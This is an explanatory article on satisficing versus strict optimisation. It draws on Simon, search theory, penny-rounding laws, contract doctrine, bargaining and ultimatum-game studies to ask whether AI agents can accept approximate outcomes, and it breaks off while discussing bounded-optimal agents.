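# Satisficing and strict optimisation: can AI agents accept approximate outcomes as people do?

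## What is the difference between satisficing and optimising?

A satisficer accepts an option once it meets a set standard, while an optimiser compares the options and takes the best. The distinction comes from a dispute in economics and psychology about how people decide, and it now also applies to computer programs that bargain, search and pursue targets for their users.

Suppose a shop asks $100 for an item and the buyer has only $99.95. Most sellers would accept it. Five cents is worth almost nothing, arguing over it takes time and annoys the customer, and losing the sale would cost far more. A seller who accepts has probably not worked this out. She treats $99.95 as if it were $100. She would not do the same for $60, so her leniency has a limit, though she may never have had to say what it is.

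The shortfall is the amount by which an outcome misses what someone asked for, is owed or aimed at, here five cents. An agent's tolerance, written ε (epsilon) in formulas, is the largest shortfall that the agent treats as none. The outside option is what a party gets if the bargain fails. The seller's outside option is to keep the item and wait for another buyer. If that is worth $70 to her, she would accept $99.95 even with no tolerance if the only alternative were to lose the buyer. Tolerance matters when a refusal might bring in the full price, for example because the buyer may have another coin in his coat. A seller with zero tolerance then has some reason to ask for the missing five cents.

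Utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the formula as V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ), where P is a prospect that yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ. If each euro counts as one unit of utility, a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chance has an expected utility of 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to 0.

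A strict optimiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, however small the difference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, even without calculating it. One condition is that the agent can rank any two prospects and that its rankings never run in a circle. Another is that mixing the same third prospect into two others in equal proportion doesn't change how those two rank. Because no difference in expected utility is too small to count, a seller who lets five cents go must either value something besides the price, such as her time or the customer's goodwill, or be choosing by some other rule.

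### Simon's account

The strict optimiser is close to what economists call economic man, who knows all his options, foresees the consequences of each and can do whatever calculation is needed to find the best one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed replacing economic man with a chooser who has limited information and computing capacity, as real organisms do. Simon saw no evidence that people facing a choice of any complexity make, or could make, the calculations the theory requires.

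Simon used chess to get a rough measure of the gap between satisficing and optimising. From a middle-game position, sixteen moves (eight for each player) allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon tried a more modest procedure on two such positions. He looked for a move that led to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's replies, and dropped the move if one of them spoiled it. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. The player needs only a good move, which is far easier to recognise than the best one.

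Simon's other running example is the sale of a house, where the owner regards $15,000 as the lowest acceptable price. He wrote that psychologists would call this boundary the aspiration level, the standard an option must meet before a satisficer accepts it. Economists would put the boundary at the price where the owner is indifferent between selling and not selling, which is the value of his outside option. The two prices can differ, since an owner who would be no worse off selling at $13,000 may still hold out for $15,000.

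Simon considered the obvious objection that $16,000 and $25,000 may both be satisfactory prices for a house, but any sensible owner would prefer $25,000. One of his replies is that offers may come one at a time, and the owner may have to accept or reject each before he sees the next, in which case he never gets to choose between the two prices. Another is that extra money can matter so little beyond some point that rating prices only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory comes close enough to what the owner wants. This second reply is more convincing when the difference is five cents than when it is $9,000.

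An agent's aspiration level rises when it finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it struggles to find them. Repeated failures lower the level until an option meets it, so the search tends to end with a choice. An agent can also respond to failure by widening its search to options it had not considered, and Simon's more persistent organisms rely more on this than on lowering their standards.

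When several things matter, the agent can set a separate minimum level for each. Someone comparing two jobs may want a certain salary, a tolerable climate and reasonably pleasant work. If Vᵢ is what a job offers on criterion i and kᵢ is the minimum level for that criterion, the job is satisfactory when Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i. The job-seeker doesn't have to decide how many dollars a degree of warmth is worth, but an optimiser does, because finding the best job requires a single ranking of all of them.

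The 1955 paper has no name for this way of choosing. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, trace the term to a second article that Simon published in 1956. There he described an organism with very limited mental powers that keeps itself alive by a satisficing strategy well suited to its surroundings. The word joins "satisfy" and "suffice". Artinger and colleagues reduce Simon's basic model to three steps:

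1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets or exceeds it, and take that option.
3. If nothing has passed within a fixed period, change the level by some amount and go back to searching.

An optimiser, like a satisficer, can use a threshold. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out how an optimiser would sell the house. If the owner knew the probability of every offer on every future day, the lowest price he should accept today would equal the price he could expect by refusing today and choosing optimally from then on. He can calculate this by working backwards from the last day. Suppose each day brings one offer of 80, 90 or 100, with equal chance, and he must take whatever comes on the last day. The last day is then worth 90 on average, so on the day before he should accept 90 or more. One day earlier, waiting is worth (90 + 90 + 100) / 3, or about 93.3, because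 he would refuse an offer of 80 the next day and expect 90 on the last. He should therefore accept only an offer of 100 that day.

An ordinary owner does not have those probabilities. He uses what Simon called a "bumbling kind of rationality", setting his price quite high at first, watching what people offer and moving the price up or down until an offer meets it. An optimiser would instead calculate his lowest acceptable price from all the offers that might still come. Whether the ordinary owner is making a mistake depends partly on how much time, effort and money searching and calculating would take.

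### Four rules that share the name

Later writers have used Simon's word "satisficing" in many senses. Artinger and colleagues found that, in its widest sense, it covers any way of deciding that does not optimise. Four narrower rules also recur, and they can lead to different choices from the same options.

Suppose the seller receives offers of 80, 92, 97 and 100, in that order, and all stay open. Her aspiration level A is 90, and her utility u is the price. In the formulas, xₜ is the offer at position t, p is a plan whose outcome may be uncertain, and E is the expected value.

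| Rule | Formula | Choice among 80, 92, 97, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict optimiser | take x with u(x) = max u | 100 |
| (a) Stop at the first acceptable option | take xₜ for the smallest t with u(xₜ) ≥ A | 92 |
| (b) Value everything above the threshold equally | v(x) = 1 if u(x) ≥ A, otherwise 0; maximise E[v] | indifferent between 92, 97 and 100 |
| (c) Accept any plan whose expected utility passes | accept p if E[u(p)] ≥ A | 92, 97 or 100 |
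| (d) Accept anything within ε of the best, with ε = 5 | accept x if u(x) ≥ max u − ε | 97 or 100 |

Rule (a) is the one in Simon's house sale. The seller needs only her standard and the offer in front of her, and she never sees 97 or 100 because she has already stopped. The result depends on the order in which offers arrive. If the same four offers had come in reverse order, she would have taken 100. When the agent decides what to look at first, an observer may be unable to predict the choice at all. Simon made this point about a chess player with several ways to force mate. Predicting which one he will play requires a theory of the order in which he examines them.

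Rule (b) changes what the agent values, but the agent is still a strict optimiser. Its utility function has a single step, so three of the four offers tie, and the rule does not determine which of them the seller takes. According to Artinger and colleagues, one of the first models of this kind came from Karl Borch in 1968. His decision maker wants only to keep the probability of bankruptcy as low as possible, so all solvent outcomes count the same for him.

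Rule (d) sets the cut-off a fixed tolerance below the best offer. With a best offer of 100 and a tolerance of 5, the cut-off is 95, which excludes the 92 that rule (a) accepts. If a fifth offer of 110 came in, the cut-off would rise to 105 and all four earlier offers would fail, while 92 would remain acceptable under the other three rules. The seller also has to know what the best outcome is. In the shop this is easy, because the asking price of $100 serves as the best outcome and anything from $95 up would pass. A house seller who has seen two offers and expects more would have to guess at the rest to apply the rule.

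Rules (b) and (c) allow the same offers when every outcome is certain, but they differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the item is a concert ticket that will be worthless tomorrow, and the seller must commit to one buyer today. One buyer offers 92 in cash. Another promises 120 but needs a loan, which has a 0.8 probability of being approved. If it isn't, the seller gets nothing. Selling to the second buyer has an expected value of 0.8 × 120 = 96.

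A strict optimiser takes the promise, since 96 is more than 92. Rule (c) permits either plan, because both figures exceed 90. A seller who follows rule (b) considers only the chance of getting at least 90, which is 1 for the cash and 0.8 for the promise, so she takes the cash. If a third buyer offers a 95% chance of 94 and otherwise nothing, the expected value is 89.3. Rule (c) excludes this plan, even though it would very likely bring in more than 90, while rule (b) ranks it above the promise. Rule (b) concerns how likely a good enough outcome is, and rule (c) concerns how good the average outcome is. Neither guarantees restraint in a capable agent. An agent following rule (b) still prefers a probability of 0.999 to one of 0.99, and rule (c) permits any plan with a high enough expected value, however extreme the plan is.

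People may well care about both the threshold and the amount. In 2008, Enrico Diecidue and Jeroen van de Ven proposed a formula that combines the two. It takes a plan's expected utility, adds a bonus μ times the probability of landing above the aspiration level, and subtracts a penalty λ times the probability of landing below it. For the ticket, the cash scores 92 + μ and the promised 120 scores 96 + 0.8μ − 0.2λ. The seller takes the cash if μ and λ total more than 20. If they total less, the seller chooses the promised 120, as a strict optimiser would.

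In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) worked out several of these rules for an agent that must learn what its options are worth. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine levers without knowing their average payoffs. One version of their satisficer wants a lever whose average payoff is at least some threshold M, which is in effect rule (c). This fits an animal that needs a certain amount of food by nightfall and can make up for a poor hour with a good one. Another version, close to rule (b), is for cases where each payoff has to be good enough. The agent counts how often a lever pays at least M and wants that frequency to be high.

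The second version favours reliable levers. For payoffs that follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation σ, the lever most likely to pay at least M is the one with the largest (m − M)/σ. With M at 90, a lever that averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20 has a ratio of 0.5 and reaches the threshold about 69% of the time. A lever that averages 95 with a standard deviation of 2.5 has a ratio of 2 and reaches it about 98% of the time. A strict optimiser of payoff would pull the first lever because its average is higher.

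An agent that is still learning about its levers can satisfice in a second way, by accepting less than full certainty that its lever is satisfactory. Reverdy and colleagues use δ for the amount of doubt it accepts. If δ is zero, the agent never stops exploring, because no finite number of pulls brings certainty, but with any δ above zero it can settle on a set of acceptable levers after a finite time. For rule (d), they cite a lower bound on the number of pulls needed to find a lever within ε of the best. The bound is proportional to log(1/δ)/ε², so halving ε quadruples it.

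## How do people treat small shortfalls in payments and bargains?

People forgive small shortfalls in everyday payments, and often in contracts and bargains, but they sometimes reject a good deal over a gap that would have cost them little. Cash payments are the simplest case, because the amounts are exact and the shortfall is a few cents.

### Cash payments and the end of the penny

Shy's *Rounding Rules and Cash Inflation When We No Longer Make Cents*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, uses a survey in which US adults record their payments over three days. In October 2024, 1,994 of them recorded 3,896 in-person cash payments. Of these, 72% ended in zero cents, so nobody needed a penny to make them, and about another 5% ended in five cents. The share ending in zero rose with the size of the payment. Shy takes this as a sign that both sides care less about pennies when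 the sum is large.

The 72% figure overstates how often people let a few cents go. Some bills, such as instalments, are often round from the start. Sometimes the buyer or seller dropped the odd cents, and sometimes the respondent paid $8.63 but wrote down $8.60, against the survey's instructions. Researchers cannot tell from the answers which of these happened. Cash-register records would not help, since they show what the customer owed, not what the customer paid. Shy concludes that only watching people pay would give accurate data, but that this would be very expensive.

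The United States has since turned this habit into a rule. Shy dates the end of penny production to August 2025, but the United States Mint (2025) struck the last penny for circulation on 12 November 2025. Each penny cost 3.69 cents to make. Pennies remain legal tender, but many shops can no longer get enough to give exact change.

Livingston and Wanko (2025), in *Elimination of the Penny*, a report for the National Conference of State Legislatures, describe the method that most experts recommend. The shop adds up the bill, including tax, and rounds a cash total to the nearest five cents. Totals ending in 1, 2, 6 or 7 go down, and totals ending in 3, 4, 8 or 9 go up. A bill of $8.63 becomes $8.65 in cash and stays at $8.63 by card. If all ten final digits are equally common, the changes cancel out:

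−1 − 2 + 2 + 1 − 1 − 2 + 2 + 1 = 0

Real totals are less evenly spread, so Shy applied the rule to the recorded payments. Rounding added an average of 0.04 cents per payment, or 0.19 cents counting only the payments that needed rounding. The increase was between 0.001% and 0.01% of what people paid, too small to distinguish statistically from zero. The estimate assumes that shops don't set their prices to make totals round up.

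*States Respond to Penny Pinching with Rounding Legislation* (Adams and Phillips, 2026) reports that sixteen states had rounding laws in force by 10 August 2026, and that Missouri and Connecticut had passed laws that would take effect later. Most of these laws use the rule above. Florida leaves the decision to the merchant, while Arizona requires sellers to round if they have no pennies or do not use them. On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed the federal Common Cents Act, which lets businesses nationwide round cash totals to the nearest nickel.

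Shops wanted these laws because the older ones did not allow even small differences. Customers could previously sue a business that failed to give exact change, even if the rounding was in their favour, as CBS News reported in *Trump signs Common Cents Act into law* (2026). Some states, counties and cities also forbid shops to charge cash customers more than others, which a shop does when it rounds a cash total of $8.63 up to $8.65. Oregon and Connecticut had to add exceptions to their statutes for differences of up to two cents.

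This tolerance ends where paying the exact amount takes no extra effort. The Treasury Department's *Penny Production Cessation FAQs* recommend that shops keep charging cards and cheques to the exact cent. Streamlined Sales Tax's *Penny Elimination* (2026) explains that retailers must still calculate sales tax to the third decimal place before rounding it to a cent. People drop the odd cents in cash largely because coins are a nuisance to carry and count, and now to obtain. A program that pays electronically doesn't have that reason to be lenient.

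### Small defects in contracts

Courts have long had to decide how closely a person must keep a promise before the other side has to pay. They apply nearly opposite rules to building work and to goods.

Under the doctrine of substantial performance, a builder who has done almost everything the contract requires can collect the price, less an allowance for any defect. The standard American example is *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, which New York's highest court decided in 1921. The builder had built a country house for more than $77,000. The contract called for pipe made by one manufacturer, Reading, but through a subcontractor's oversight much of the pipe came from other makers, though it was just as good. The owner withheld the last $3,483 and wanted the pipe replaced, which would have meant tearing open finished walls. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for a majority of four to three, ruled that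 the owner had to pay and could deduct only the difference the pipe made to the value of the house, which was little or nothing.

In many sales of goods, the perfect tender rule lets a buyer reject goods that fail "in any respect" to match the contract. The rule appears in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that almost every US state has adopted for such sales. English courts applied a similar rule in *Arcos v. Ronaasen* (1933). The buyers had ordered wooden staves half an inch thick for making cement barrels, and most of the staves that arrived were up to a sixteenth of an inch thicker. Lord Atkin wrote that "a ton does not mean about a ton", and the House of Lords let the buyers refuse all the staves, even though they would have made perfectly good barrels.

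Atkin added that businesspeople in a normal market often accept goods that are nearly right, but become keen to enforce their strict rights when prices fall. After a fall in price, the buyer can get the same staves for less elsewhere. The extra sixteenth of an inch gives him a lawful way out of a bargain he regrets because of the price.

Lawyers commonly explain the difference between the two rules by pointing out that a seller can offer rejected staves to someone else, but a builder can't take back a house that stands on another person's land. The rule for goods has also become less strict. American sellers often get a second chance to deliver the right goods, and since the 1990s English law has stopped business buyers from rejecting goods over a breach so slight that rejection would be unreasonable.

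The court made Mr Kent, the owner of the house, accept a shortfall that he was unwilling to tolerate. A legal rule can therefore make someone settle for approximate performance even when they would rather insist on the exact terms.

### Meeting halfway

In haggling, neither side owes the other a fixed amount, so each compares an offer with what they asked for. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examined about 7.1 million negotiations from seven settings. In one, car dealers bargained by telephone after bidding at auction fell short of the seller's minimum price. In another, contestants on a Spanish television show had three minutes to find a passer-by who could answer a question and to agree on a price for the answer. The oldest records came from tariff talks between governments in 1950 and 1951.

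The researchers looked for split-the-difference offers, which lie halfway between the two most recent offers on the table. They measured how far each new offer moved towards the other side:

γₜ = (pₜ − pₜ₋₂) / (pₜ₋₁ − pₜ₋₂)

Here pₜ is the new offer, pₜ₋₁ is the other side's last offer and pₜ₋₂ is the bargainer's own last offer. If a seller asks $200, the buyer bids $160 and the seller comes down to $180, then γ = (180 − 200) / (160 − 200) = 0.5, which means the seller has given up half the gap. A γ of 0 means the bargainer has not moved, and a γ of 1 means he has matched the other side's last offer. In all seven settings, the offers bunched at 0.5.

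| Setting | Negotiations | Ended in agreement | Later offers accepted | Offers that split the difference | Extra chance of acceptance for a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, between dealers | 21,734 | 59% | 38% | 18% | 12.0 points |
| Injury claims, before trial | 74,356 | 94% | 34% | 4% | 21.9 points |
| Spanish television show | 204 | 91% | 26% | 14% | 15.1 points |
| Auto rickshaw rides, Jaipur | 2,058 | 39% | 20% | 19% | 5.7 points (not significant) |
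| Houses, Colorado | 176 | 73% | 73% | 8% | 15.8 points (not significant) |
| Trade tariffs | 44,048 | 8% | 7% | 17% | 6.8 points |
| eBay | 6,976,776 | 29% | 20% | 12% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares the acceptance rate for split offers with the rate the general trend would predict at that point. Acceptance tends to rise with γ, because people accept generous offers more often than mean ones, but it jumps above the trend at exactly one half. In five of the seven settings, people accepted a split more readily than an offer slightly better for them. In the example, the buyer would be more likely to take $180 than $179. The two exceptions are housing, where the sample is small, and rickshaws, where few offers fell close enough to the midpoint for a good comparison.

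A buyer who cared only about money and learned nothing from the form of an offer would never prefer $180 to $179. Buyers who do prefer $180 may be learning something from the form of the offer. Keniston and colleagues proved that two fully rational bargainers could keep splitting the difference if each took any other offer as a sign of weakness and held out for more. But the same kind of reasoning can support infinitely many other patterns of offers, so it cannot explain why people settle on the halfway point.

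Their preferred explanation relies on simpler reasoning. Suppose a seller asks $100, and the buyer refuses and bids $50. A buyer who values the item at less than $100 would certainly refuse, while one who values it at more might accept. Judging from the refusal alone, then, $100 is the most the item could be worth to the buyer. If the seller refuses $50, the same reasoning makes $50 the least it could be worth to her. The two therefore have at most $50 to share, and a price of $75 divides it equally. That price may be far from an equal split of the real gain, which neither of them knows.

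The figures are mostly correlations, and people who make split offers may differ in other ways from people who don't. The rickshaw data provide a partial check because some of the surveyors hiring the rides read their counteroffers from a script. Split offers again appeared to raise acceptance in those negotiations, though whether a scripted offer landed on the midpoint still depended on the driver's last price.

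Other patterns suggest that splitting the difference is a convention. In the used-car data, 18% of offers fell halfway between the two latest offers, compared with 5% halfway between earlier ones. On eBay, a bargainer who had just received a split offer was 12.5 percentage points more likely to reply with another. The published version of the study, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (2024), adds that split offers are less likely to make the other side walk away.

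Bargainers were less likely to split the difference when one opening offer was only a small fraction of the other, in all six settings where the researchers could test this. An insurer facing an inflated injury claim, for example, would give away too much by meeting it halfway. A demand can also be so extreme that the other side no longer feels bound to respond fairly.

In every setting, at least four in five offers did not split the difference, and bargainers usually stayed closer to their own last figure than to the other side's. Leuphana University Lüneburg's *Study on successful negotiation on the Internet published* (2023) summarises an analysis of 26 million eBay transactions, which found that buyers and sellers do not usually meet in the middle of their opening bids. This is compatible with some offers splitting the difference, because an offer can lie midway between the latest two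 prices and still be far from the midpoint of the first two.

People also favour round figures. In *Deal or no deal*, Petrowsky and colleagues (2023) compared buyers' offers with sellers' list prices in over 25 million eBay negotiations. Offers of exactly 50%, 75% or 90% of the list price failed markedly less often than offers just above or below. On a $100 item, an offer of $50.10 is therefore more likely to fail than one of $50, although the seller would get ten cents more. Buyers also did better when they copied the form of the seller's price, for example offering $30.13 for an item listed at $40.13.

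These results are correlations too. Splitting the difference may partly explain the appeal of 50%, which is the midpoint between nothing and the list price, but it can't explain the appeal of 75% or 90%. In both studies people were more tolerant of a price that was easy to recognise as reasonable, and a bargaining program that used only the amounts would not account for this.

### Refusing a low offer

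The ultimatum game isolates the decision to refuse an offer. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so a responder who cares only about his own money should accept any positive amount. Economists have run the game with people since the early 1980s, and researchers now also run it with language models.

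In ultimatum games, responders almost always accept an equal split but frequently reject offers well below it. In a 2004 meta-analysis, *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers overall. Rejections were rarer when the offered share was larger and when there was more money to divide.

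Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple account in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They assumed that people dislike having less than others and, to a lesser degree, dislike having more. If player i receives xᵢ and player j receives xⱼ, then player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

α measures how much player i minds being behind, and β how much he minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a proposer has $10 and offers $2 to a responder with α = 1. Accepting gives the responder a utility of 2 − (8 − 2) = −4, and refusing gives him 0, so he refuses. He would accept $4, which gives him a utility of 4 − (6 − 4) = 2.

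To find the lowest share he would accept, set the total at 1 and let s be the responder's share. If s is below one half, the proposer keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s. The responder accepts when

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0

s(1 + 2α) ≥ α

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

For α = 0.6, the lowest acceptable share is 0.6 / 2.2, or about 27%. A person with α = 0 doesn't mind being behind and accepts anything. As α grows, the threshold approaches one half without reaching it. Fehr and Schmidt thought that in a realistic population about 30% of people would have α = 0, 30% would have α = 0.5, 30% would have α = 1 and 10% would have α = 4. Their lowest acceptable shares would be 0, 25%, 33% and 44% respectively, so 40% of responders would turn down an offer of 30%.

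Even a responder who strongly dislikes being behind accepts an offer just short of half. If he has α = 1 and gets $49.95 out of $100, the proposer is ahead by ten cents, and the inequality lowers the responder's utility by only 0.10. He still notices the missing five cents, so his tolerance is zero. In the model he is a strict optimiser who values something besides money, and the same formula leads him to refuse $2 out of $10.

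The model's threshold is a share of the total, so the same person would reject 20% of $10 and 20% of $10,000, but real responders are less consistent. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues tested stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees in India, using instructions that encouraged low offers. As the stakes grew, the rejection rate fell towards zero. People are less willing to punish an unfair offer when doing so means giving up a large sum.

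### Deals that fail although both sides could gain

It is harder to tell whether a refusal was a mistake outside the laboratory. About 41% of the used-car negotiations in the table ended without a sale, and some of those cars were probably worth more to the seller than to the buyer. A researcher has to know what the car was worth to each side to distinguish these cases from sales that would have benefited both.

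Bradley Larsen, one of the economists behind the split-the-difference study, used the auctions held before the bargaining to estimate limits on those values. He found that dealers lost some sales that would have left both sides better off. Theory predicts some such losses even among perfectly rational bargainers, because when each side knows only its own value, a seller may hold out for a price the buyer cannot pay, even though a lower price would have suited both. But *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) reports that Larsen attributed the losses mainly to behaviour.

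Bochet and colleagues studied bargaining in a laboratory, where they could set the values themselves. Pairs of people bargained by computer over three items, only some of which were worth trading. Some pairs knew the total gain available and which items to trade, so they had only to divide the money, while others knew neither. As in the field data, bargainers most often answered a demand by proposing the midpoint between it and their own last offer.

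More information led to more agreements when the gain was small, but it also gave people a reason to fight when the gain was large. Some insisted on an equal split, others insisted on a larger share, and some delayed, hoping the other side would give in before the negotiation collapsed. Concerns about fairness played no part among the pairs who did not know the total, because they could not tell whether they were getting less than an equal share.

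### Accident or affront

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a responder's choice depends only on the amounts. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003). Proposers chose between two ways of dividing 10 points. One always gave 8 to the proposer and 2 to the responder, and the researchers varied the other.

| Alternative open to the proposer (proposer / responder) | Responders who rejected 8 / 2 |
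|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 44% |
| 2 / 8 | 27% |
| none (8 / 2 was the only choice) | 18% |
| 10 / 0 | 9% |

The responder was offered the same 2 points each time, and the model predicts the same rejection rate throughout. Responders rejected the offer about five times as often when the proposer had passed over an equal split as when the only alternative was worse for the responder. Some still refused when the proposer had no choice, so the inequality itself also matters.

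Cardozo drew a similar line in the pipe case. He excused the builder because the mistake was innocent, and he made clear that a builder who departed from the contract on purpose could not expect the same leniency, even though the house would have been worth the same.

Whether people accept a small shortfall depends on its size relative to what is at stake, on what people customarily let pass, and on whether it looks like an accident or an insult. A shopkeeper may accept $99.95 for a $100 item from a customer who has emptied his pockets to find it, since the missing five cents is only one two-thousandth of the price. If he instead put a $100 note back in his wallet and counted out $99.95, she would lose the same five cents but might well refuse.

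## Is settling for less than the best ever rational?

Settling for less than the best is rational when searching for something better would take more time, effort or money than the likely improvement is worth. In simple cases, economists can calculate exactly when to stop searching. Philosophers disagree about whether settling can also be rational when the better option would take no extra time, effort or money.

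### When to stop looking

Suppose a seller rates offers from 0 to 1, and each new offer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Every look at a new offer costs her c in time and advertising, and she can go on looking for as long as she likes. If the best offer so far is worth r, the next one helps her only if it is higher. The chance of that is 1 − r, and the average improvement when it happens is half of 1 − r, so the expected gain from one more look is

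∫ᵣ¹ (x − r) dx = (1 − r)² / 2

She should look again while this gain is larger than c and stop once it is smaller. The two are equal when

c = (1 − r)² / 2, or r = 1 − √(2c)

Her best rule is to accept the first offer above r. She only has to think one step ahead because nothing changes between looks, so an offer that is too low today will still be too low tomorrow.

If a look costs 0.02, then (1 − r)² = 0.04 and r = 0.8. One offer in five is above 0.8, so she needs five looks on average. The offer she accepts is worth 0.9 on average and the five looks cost 0.1, which leaves her with 0.8. This equals r because r is the value to her of continuing to search, and she should accept any offer worth more than that. Core2Learn's *13.5 Search*, part of an economics textbook, gives the same result for a buyer, whose highest acceptable price equals the total she expects to spend if she keeps searching,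 including the cost of the search. Holding out for a lower price than this makes no sense in a shop, but it may when she is bargaining, because a refusal can bring the price down.

This seller is a strict optimiser, but she behaves like one of Simon's satisficers with an aspiration level of 0.8. She takes an offer of 0.83 even though the next might be 0.99. Anyone who saw only her choices could not tell which she was until the cost of looking changed.

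| Cost per look | Lowest acceptable offer | Average number of looks | Average total cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.01 |

Whenever the cost of looking falls by three quarters, the optimiser looks twice as many times and halves the gap between her threshold and a perfect offer. If looking cost nothing, she would accept no offer below 1. A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level would keep accepting 0.83 in every row of the table. One who adjusts his level, as Simon described, would raise it only after noticing that good offers came easily.

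A seller who stops at the first good offer does better on average than one who decides in advance how many offers to collect and then takes the best. The economist George Stigler described shoppers in 1961 as using the second method, with each one fixing the number of prices to compare. The best of n offers is worth n/(n + 1) on average. If each look costs 0.02, the best number to collect is six, which leaves 6/7 − 0.12, or about 0.74, compared with 0.8 for the seller who stops at the first good offer. The seller who collects six pays for all of them even if the first is worth 0.97. A seller who insisted on comparing fifty could expect a best offer of 0.98, but would spend 1.00 finding it.

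Options often differ in what they might be worth. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1979 how to search among them, and *Optimal Search and One-Sided Search* (2015), a set of University of Helsinki lecture slides, states his rule. Each option has its own reservation value. The searcher starts with the option whose reservation value is highest and stops when the best thing she has found is worth more than the reservation value of every option she hasn't examined.

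Suppose it costs 2 to look at either of two options. The safe one is worth 50 or 70 with equal chance, and the long shot is worth 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The safe option has a reservation value of 66, because 0.5 × (70 − 66) = 2, and the long shot has one of 90, because 0.2 × (100 − 90) = 2. An optimiser starts with the higher reservation value, so she looks at the long shot first, even though it is worth only 20 on average and the safe option is worth 60. She can stop if the long shot pays off and still take the safe option if it doesn't.

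A deadline makes the threshold fall as time runs out, as it did in Simon's house sale. Mathematicians call this kind of sale the Cayley–Moser problem. *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (2025) studies a version in which offers arrive at random times.

### Missing the best by a little

The seller with r = 0.8 has no tolerance around her threshold. She turns down 0.79 every time. But she would lose very little by getting the threshold slightly wrong. If she accepts the first offer above t, she can expect

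V(t) = (1 + t)/2 − c/(1 − t)

The first term is the average offer she accepts, and the second is the average cost of finding it. When c is 0.02, the optimal threshold of 0.8 gives her an average net return of 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.79 reduces that return to 0.79976, a loss of about 0.00024. An error of 0.02 loses nearly four times as much, but that is still only about 0.0009.

The same thing happens near the top of any smooth curve. If x* is the best choice and an agent misses it by δ, then

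u(x* − δ) ≈ u(x*) − δ·u′(x*) + ½δ²·u″(x*)

The curve is flat at the top, so u′(x*) = 0 and the middle term disappears. The loss is about ½|u″(x*)|δ². Economists call this loss second-order because it depends on the square of the error. In the seller's case u″ is −5, so the formula gives 2.5δ², or 0.00025 for an error of 0.01.

This justifies a relaxed attitude to choices such as what price to ask or how long to wait, where going too far in either direction does harm, but it does not justify accepting $99.95 for a $100 item. The benefit of receiving more money does not level off near a peak, so a seller who gets five cents less is five cents worse off. The argument also doesn't apply where a small error changes the outcome abruptly. A traveller who reaches the platform a minute after the last train has left loses far more than the square of a small number.

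An error that causes only a second-order loss to the person who makes it can cause a much larger loss to other people. Suppose a firm is the only seller of a product that costs nothing to make, and it sells 100 − p units at a price of p. Its profit, p(100 − p), is highest at a price of 50, when it is 2,500. If the firm carelessly charges 52, its profit falls to 2,496, a loss of 4. The customers' benefit, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 1,250 to 1,152, a loss of 98. Profit changes little near its maximum, but the customers' benefit is not at a maximum there, so each small rise in price makes them worse off.

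In 1985, George Akerlof and Janet Yellen built a theory of recessions on near-rational behaviour, which falls short of the best choice but leaves the person worse off by only a second-order amount. In their model, some firms leave their prices and wages alone when the money supply changes by a fraction s. Those firms lose an amount on the order of s², which is hardly worth correcting, but output and employment change by an amount on the order of s. For a 5% change, s² is 0.0025 and s is 0.05. An agent acting for someone else can do harm in the same way if it ignores errors that barely affect its own measure of success but have a much larger effect on its employer's.

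### When thinking has a cost too

The seller's rule includes the cost of looking at offers but not the effort of working out the rule. To find r, she has to know how likely each offer is and then do the calculation. She could first ask whether the calculation is worth the trouble, but answering that takes effort as well, and so does deciding whether to ask. If every decision needs its own calculation to justify it, the process never ends.

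In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian reviewed the standards that AI researchers had set for their programs. The first was perfect rationality, which is strict optimisation at every moment. No agent can meet it outside trivial settings, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. Much AI research had instead aimed for programs that eventually find what would have been the right choice when they started. A chess program of this kind finds the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

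The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that an agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. For each decision, it would do the calculations that gave the best result for the time they took. Russell and Subramanian objected that choosing the best calculations is often harder than the original problem, which brings back the regress of deliberating about how to deliberate.

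Their solution was to stop judging single decisions and judge the whole program. If M is a machine, E is its environment and V measures how well a program l performs there, the best program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over every program l that M can run

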